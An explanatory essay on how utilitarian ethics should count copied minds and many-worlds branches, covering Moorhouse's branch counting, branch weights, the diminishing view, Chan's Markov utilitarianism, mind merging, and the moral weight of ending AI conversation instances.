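Giving quantum branches equal weight causes trouble too, even if there are only finitely many, because the number of branches keeps growing. Moorhouse (2020), in *Ethics in Many Worlds*, imagines a simplified multiverse in which every branch splits into two each day. If we count branches, one person today has 2^n successors after n days. A good that all of them enjoy on day n then counts 2^n times.

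Moorhouse imagines choosing between a five-hour spa visit today and a two-hour visit in ten days. Contrary to common sense, he should choose the later visit, because 1,024 successors would enjoy it, for a total of 2,048 hours. But he should have an unpleasant dental procedure today, even if it takes all day, because a half-hour appointment in ten days would mean a total of 512 hours in the chair. He suggests imagining that you are choosing for somebody else, which keeps questions about personal identity out of the example.

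Doubt about the physics barely weakens the argument. After thirty days the multiplier is over a billion, so even someone who gave the many-worlds theory a one-in-a-million chance would have an expected multiplier of about a thousand. Moorhouse compares this to Pascal's wager. The argument doesn't apply to theories that rank outcomes by average welfare, because extra branches don't change the average, but he doesn't consider that a good reason to adopt one.

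### Killing now or later

Suppose someone has thirty good days left, each worth 1, and a killer can strike today or wait until the last day. If we count branches, killing today removes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^29 good days. If each branch has half the weight of the one it split from, every day is worth 1 in total and killing today removes 30. The last row of the table is about a different victim, who will have thirty good days left when a bomb goes off in ten days.

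| Act, carried out in every branch | Loss if branches count equally | Loss if branches count by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Kill today, with thirty good days left | 1,073,741,823 | 30 |
| Kill the same person on the last day | 536,870,912 | 1 |
| Kill someone in ten days who will then have thirty left | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 30 |

Counting branches makes the last day worth slightly more than all the earlier days together. It would justify killing the person today to give somebody else one extra good day a month from now, because that day would be worth 2^30, which is 1 more than the total for the person's 30 remaining days. If branches are weighted instead of counted, the killing loses 30 days' worth of value to gain one.

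A commenter on Moorhouse's post proposed counting the people who have had an experience by the end. The same number of successors will eventually have the spa visit in their past, whichever day it happens. For killing, this count gives the same ratios as weight. After thirty days there are 2^30 branches, and each one's history is missing thirty of the victim's days if the killer struck today, or one day if the killer waited until the last day. But the ratios match only because all the branches in the example split equally often. Otherwise, a history followed by more splitting would count for more.

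A philosopher of physics told Moorhouse that his conclusion probably depends on being able to count branches. One commenter shows that this is a problem because a tiny change in a quantum state can change the count. A state with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has one branch and a state with coefficients (1, x, x, x) has four, even if x is so tiny that the weights barely change. Nobody can know a state precisely enough to rule out a tiny x.

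Moorhouse still isn't sure that a constant total weight means a constant amount of experience. Perhaps all the minds existed before the split. He tests this idea by imagining a conscious computer made of wires. Splitting every wire makes two computers, and ten rounds of splitting make 1,024. He finds it absurd that the original already contained 1,024 minds. He suggests that overlapping worlds might instead support a single mind, as a dozen aligned sheets of cellophane printed with the same picture might show a single image. Splitting would then create new minds, and value would again grow rapidly.

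This extends the disagreement about wires to branches but doesn't settle it. Bostrom thought insulating the halves of a computer from each other creates a second experience, while under Christiano's measure the thick computer already has as much weight as the two thin ones combined.

Moorhouse also objects that value needn't be conserved just because physical stuff is. An emulated brain running on lead components isn't worth more than the same emulation on lighter ones. He also asks whether our welfare matters much less than it did yesterday if our branch has a minute fraction of yesterday's weight. A commenter replied that measure is a generalized count of experiences, not a property of any one of them. Utilitarians already multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it, without supposing that this makes each person's experience fainter.

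### Ignoring copies but weighing branches

*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that the Ignore-Copies view, which gives exact copies no extra value, conflicts with the usual explanations of probability in Everett's theory. Someone who holds this view may therefore not be entitled to use weights.

Suppose three computers are in the same conscious state. In event A, two of them will receive a reward, and in event B, only one will. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that if you know you are one of N exact copies, you should assign a probability of 1/N to being each one. Each copy then has a 2/3 chance of the reward in event A and a 1/3 chance in event B, so it should prefer A. On the Ignore-Copies view, the events are equally good, because each leads to one rewarded state and one unrewarded state. To reject Elga's argument, defenders of this view have to say that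 it makes no sense for a copy to wonder which copy it is.

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, consider the moment just after a measurement, when Alice's branch has split but she hasn't yet registered the result. There are now two Alices with identical experiences, and each can be uncertain which branch she is on. Sebens and Carroll argue that an observer's credence shouldn't depend on the state of the rest of the environment, and from this principle they derive the squared-amplitude rule rather than equal probabilities for the branches. Their derivation requires that the two Alices can meaningfully wonder which branch they are on.

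One could wait until the Alices' experiences differ but neither has worked out the result, perhaps because the display is hard to read. Even on the Ignore-Copies view, there are then two people who can wonder which result they will find. But counting distinct conscious states is then a simple alternative to the quantum rule, and it gives each Alice a probability of 1/2 whatever the weights.

The decision-theoretic proof has a similar problem. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* transfers Deutsch's original version to twelve computers with the same conscious state:

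1. Six computers receive x₁ and six receive x₂. Adding k to both rewards raises the value of the game by k, reversing all gains and losses reverses its value, and swapping the groups changes nothing. It follows that the value is the average, (x₁ + x₂)/2.
2. Playing two such games in a row produces four groups of three. The value is again the average of the rewards.
3. For three groups of four, let the value be V. Adding a further equal group with a reward of exactly V shouldn't change the value, so V = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + V)/4, which gives V = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3.
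4. Now eight computers receive x₁ and four receive x₂. Let half of the eight then gain y while the other half lose y, a game worth nothing to them. This makes three groups of four, and the average is (2x₁ + x₂)/3.

If the reward is worth 12, giving it to eight computers is worth 8 and giving it to six is worth 6. On the Ignore-Copies view, both must be worth the same, so its defenders must reject the argument for computers. It would be odd for them to accept the same argument for branches. The natural step to reject is the last, because the extra game turns two distinct states into three. Greaves found the corresponding assumption to be the weak point of the quantum proof.

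The conflict affects judgments about killing. Suppose one device destroys a town in branches with a total weight of 0.99, and another does so in branches with a total weight of 0.01. With either device, the town survives in some branches and is destroyed in others. Someone who has no reason to care about weight can't explain why the first device is worse, or why it is better to drive carefully than recklessly.

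Someone who ignores exact copies may also have to ignore branch weights, depending on why they ignore copies. One reason is that the number of physical copies isn't well defined, since cutting every domino in a domino computer in half might or might not make a second mind. Branch weights avoid this problem because they are well defined, even though the number of branches isn't. Another reason is that a second run of the same experience adds nothing for anybody to feel. This also counts against branch weights, because nobody feels the weight of their branch.

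The essay describes four ways to respond. We could give up both positions. We could take the implausibility of valuing copies as evidence against many worlds, and the author became less confident in many worlds while writing the essay. We could reason in the other direction and count every experiment that confirms the quantum probabilities as evidence that copies matter. Or we could keep both positions and look for another derivation of the probabilities.

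The new derivation would have to show that the number of distinct conscious states matches the weights, but a simple count doesn't match them. Suppose Alice makes 90 measurements, each with two possible results weighted 2/3 and 1/3. There is one Alice for each of the 2^90 possible records. Under quantum theory, she should expect the heavier result about 60 times, but only about one Alice in a thousand sees it that often. If every distinct Alice counts equally, nearly all of them have evidence against the theory. Other events also split Alice's branches and might produce more distinct Alices where the weight is greater, but the author sees no reason to expect the right proportions. A commenter pointed to Robin Hanson's "mangled worlds" proposal, in which interference from large branches destroys very small ones, so counting the remaining worlds might give the right probabilities.

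The same commenter argued that keeping both positions leaves nothing to care about. Suppose someone fills a computer's memory with a few gigabytes of quantum random noise and runs whatever program results. In some branch, the noise forms every program that fits on the machine, including every mind that can run there. If extra copies add no value, we can't create or remove any such experience. The author had thought that many worlds alone might not produce so large a universe, but changed their mind after reading the argument. The operator could then switch off all 1,000 machines without moral loss, if the town would fit on such a computer. Weighting the branches avoids this result, because each random bit halves the weight of the branch where the town reappears.

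### Fewer copies or more variety

The diminishing view looks like a compromise because it gives later copies some value. One defense of it appeals to the value of variety. It holds that more people are better, and that up to a point each newcomer may add more than the last, since a conversation takes two people and a civilization may take billions. Newcomers add less only when there are so many minds that they repeat what others already do. A second computer running the same simulation beside the first therefore adds no more than doubling every transistor on a chip would. Giving the simulated person in the second computer a different taste in shirts would add a little value, and a different life would add much more.

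The obvious objection is that a good experience is good whether or not somebody else has already had it. Defenders can reply that they aren't devaluing either experience, because a pair of identical simulations still has value even though each adds nothing while the other runs. This reply is consistent, but it creates a problem if a different person controls each machine. Each operator can correctly say that switching off their own machine loses nothing of value while the other one runs. If both switch off their machines at the same time, all the value is lost, although neither act was bad on its own.

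Distant copies are harder to deal with, because if a copy in a remote galaxy counts towards the flattening, the value of a life here depends on places we can't affect. On a curve that flattens towards a ceiling of 10,000, the loss from switching off ten machines is about 9.05 if 990 others are running, but about 0.0005 if 99,990 others are. Defenders could discount only for copies within reach of one another. They could count two simulations fully if no signal from one can ever meet a signal from the other, because each copy could then be known to different observers and affect different things.

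But that reason concerns what the copies do for outsiders, so it doesn't apply to the simulated town, which has no contact with anyone. The exception also allows a resident's value to change when nothing in the town has changed. If the expansion of space carried half of the machines permanently out of reach of the rest, switching off one group would suddenly become much worse.

*I am confused about non linear utilitarian scaling*, a forum post, begins with sympathy for the diminishing view. The writer isn't sure it would harm him if a god rewound a deterministic universe and replayed the worst ten minutes of his life. He feels fine about a transporter that destroys a duplicate of him after a hundredth of a nanosecond, but less so if the duplicate has lived for a day. He infers that the total value of identical people is the same however many there are, that N very different people have N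 times the value of one, and that similar people fall in between.

He then considers a gamble in which he wins a dollar in 99 parallel worlds and loses a dollar in one. Ordinary expected value strongly favors it. But if value depends on uniqueness, 99 almost identical winners count for little more than one person, so the gains barely exceed the loss. He could make the winners as similar as he likes by locking the die in a sturdier box. He concludes that he can't combine utilitarianism, ordinary probability and value that depends on uniqueness, and he gives up uniqueness.

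His argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. He reasons that a probability and a number of copies are interchangeable because frequencies approach probabilities in a long series of trials. But this only shows how often outcomes happen, and doesn't establish what many identical outcomes are worth. If only one world is real, a 99 per cent chance of a dollar involves no copies, so someone can discount copies without discounting likely outcomes. The argument is a problem for people who believe in many worlds and discount copies, for the same reason that the twelve computers were.

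### Caring about what comes next

Tim Chan, who researches how utilitarians should add up the welfare of copied minds, set out another approach in forum posts in 2026. He starts with what people want for themselves. In *What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?*, he reasons that exact copies of his present experience would make no difference he could notice, but that he cares a great deal about how his future goes, and all his copies could say the same.

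He objects that adding up measure can go against the interests of everyone involved. Suppose 1,000 exact copies each face a mild pain of −1. The total is −1,000, so the additive view ranks this as worse than a single copy with a pain of −900. It also ranks 1,000 copies with a faint pleasure of 1 above a single copy with a pleasure of 900. In both cases, the option it favors is 900 times worse as any one copy experiences it.

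This argument is persuasive as long as we are choosing which copies to create. If 1,000 copies already exist, reaching the happier outcome means ending 999 of them. They might all agree, since they think alike, but they would be assuming that an instance loses nothing by stopping if another continues. People who reject quantum suicide don't accept that assumption.

Chan's proposal gives each state of experience s a value equal to its own welfare plus the expected value of what follows:

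V(s) = welfare(s) + Σ p(next | s) × V(next)

The formula has the same form as the Bellman equation, which reinforcement learning uses to value an agent's situation by its present and future rewards. Chan's version can also discount the future, but the examples below omit discounting. To turn the formula into an ethical theory, he adds up V over every distinct state, counting each state once however many instances share it. He calls the result Markov utilitarianism.

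Measure affects only the probabilities. If 750 of a person's 1,000 instances go on to a day worth 4 and the other 250 to a day worth −4, that future is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2.

The equation counts each moment once for itself and once more for every earlier moment that leads to it. A life with days worth 1, 2 and 3 therefore totals (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 3) = 14, while the same days in reverse order total (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 3) = 10. Chan presents this preference for lives that improve as a feature of the view. The equation also heavily favors long lives. With one moment per year, each worth 1, an eighty-year life counts for 3,240 and a forty-year life for 820. One eighty-year life then counts for nearly as much as four forty-year lives, which contain twice as many years in total.

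### When minds merge

Chan's other reason for changing how utilitarians add up welfare is that minds might merge. Suppose a single mind will suffer terribly, with a value of −100. In one case, one person turns into that mind while 999 others die peacefully. In the other, all 1,000 people merge into it. One mind suffers for the same time in both cases, so adding up experiences gives −100 for each. Chan thinks the second case is much worse, because 1,000 people face the suffering instead of one. He later learned that the philosopher Tim Campbell had written a working paper with a similar case.

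Chan assigns −100 to the future of the person who becomes the suffering mind, and another −100 to the mind itself. If the people's own last moments are neutral, the first case totals −200. In the second case, 1,000 people each have that future, so the total is −100,100. A defender of the additive view can reply that nobody suffers more in the second case, and that the larger total comes from counting the same agony 1,001 times. Chan answers that each of the 1,000 people has a point of view from which the agony is in the future.

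A critic worried that repeated splitting and merging would multiply the agony exponentially, since two options at each of 1,000 splits produce 2^1000 paths. The probabilities prevent this because when a mind divides into two halves of equal measure, each gets half the concern given to the original, and the shares add up to one again when the halves merge. The brief copies still count as separate states while they differ, so the total grows with the number of experiences that actually occur.

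Nobody knows whether very different minds could merge. Chan says merging makes people hard to count even if only near-copies can do it, for instance by erasing the one difference between them. Two people then become one without anyone obviously dying, and it is unclear how a head count should record this. Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* argues that ordinary brains raise a similar problem, because minds blur into one another and a large mind may contain many small ones. It considers several ways to amend utilitarian addition, finds none promising, and continues to count whichever systems stand out at each level.

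### The town under Chan's equation

Chan's posts don't work out what his equation implies for switching off some copies of a town, so the following example derives it from the equation. A resident has completed forty of the eighty years, with one state per year, each worth 1. The next year has a value of 40 because it leads to all the remaining years. The operator switches off ten of the resident's 1,000 instances.

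If we divide the probability among surviving successors only, the 990 instances that continue all have the same next year, so its probability is 990/990 = 1, as before. The resident's future is still worth 40, and the shutdown causes no loss. If death counts as a successor state worth zero, the next year has a probability of 0.99 and the future is worth 39.6. This is a loss of 1 per cent, the same as on the fraction view.

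The full sum differs slightly because it also includes the resident's earlier and future states. If death counts, each of the forty states so far loses 0.4, for a total of 16. The future states lose nothing as long as at least one machine runs, since each distinct state counts once.

| Machines switched off | Loss if only survivors share the probability | Loss if death is a state worth zero |
|---|---|---|
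| 10 of 1,000 | 0 | 16 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 0 | 1,598.4 |
| All 1,000 | 2,420 | 2,420 |

If only survivors count, the pattern is the same as under Unification. If death counts, most of the loss grows in proportion to the share of instances that end, and the remaining 820 is lost only when the last machine stops. The operator therefore can't use the equation to work out how bad the shutdown is until somebody decides whether death counts as a possible next state. The two sides in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* disagree about the same question.

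Chan suspects that a later moment continues an earlier one if its contents follow on coherently, even without a causal link between them. He expects to go on having experiences even if a simulation containing him ends. On that view, the residents of the ten machines continue on the other 990.

Counting death as a state is difficult when the instances are exact copies. Suppose the operator says that the ten machines were merged into the others, not destroyed. Merging exact copies looks just like switching some of them off, because every machine already contains everything the others do and no information needs to be exchanged. Yet 1 per cent is lost if the ten died, and nothing is lost if they merged, because their probabilities then pass to the shared next year. Anyone who counts death as a state therefore needs to explain what makes this case a death, probably by insisting that each instance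 can continue only through its own machine. Defenders of the additive view can easily say this, since they already think each instance has its own future to lose, but it is less natural for someone who began by saying that all the instances are the same "someone".

The survivor version permits even more if the universe is large. Chan thinks it more likely than not that every possible type of observer-moment exists somewhere, and puts only a 30 per cent chance on a world small enough for us to add or remove a type. If the town's next year occurs anywhere else, then on this version painlessly shutting down all 1,000 machines does no harm. An act can still do harm by making worse experiences more likely to follow, so torturing the residents of one machine would be harmful.

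Counting distinct states once also revives Kent's problem with tiny differences. If a fault permanently changes one pixel in the resident's view on one machine, the next forty years there consist of states that occur on no other machine. They add another 820 to the total, as much as the remaining life of an entirely different person would. To avoid this, the equation would have to discount similar states, which would bring back the diminishing view's difficulties with similarity and distance.

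### AI systems with many conversations

An AI model that serves many users runs in many instances, and nobody knows whether any of them has experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* considers the possibility that every active conversation has its own subject. If so, the instances would seldom be exact copies, because their users type different things. Counting distinct experiences would then give little reason to treat the end of one conversation as less bad because others continue, however similar the systems are. A fraction based on shared origin would still make the end of one conversation almost negligible, since all the instances started from the same trained model.

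If one subject extends across all the conversations, ending one conversation might resemble losing a small part of a mind. When minds are partly connected, it also matters whether we count subjects or mental states. If two connected people share one pain, there are two sufferers but perhaps only one painful state, so the additive view could count the pain once or twice.

*When Should We Protect AI?* raises a question about deleting one copy out of millions. If the copies are in different conversations, this question is more about similar lives than identical ones. It becomes the question about the simulated town only if the copies receive the same words and make the same random choices, so that they stay identical.
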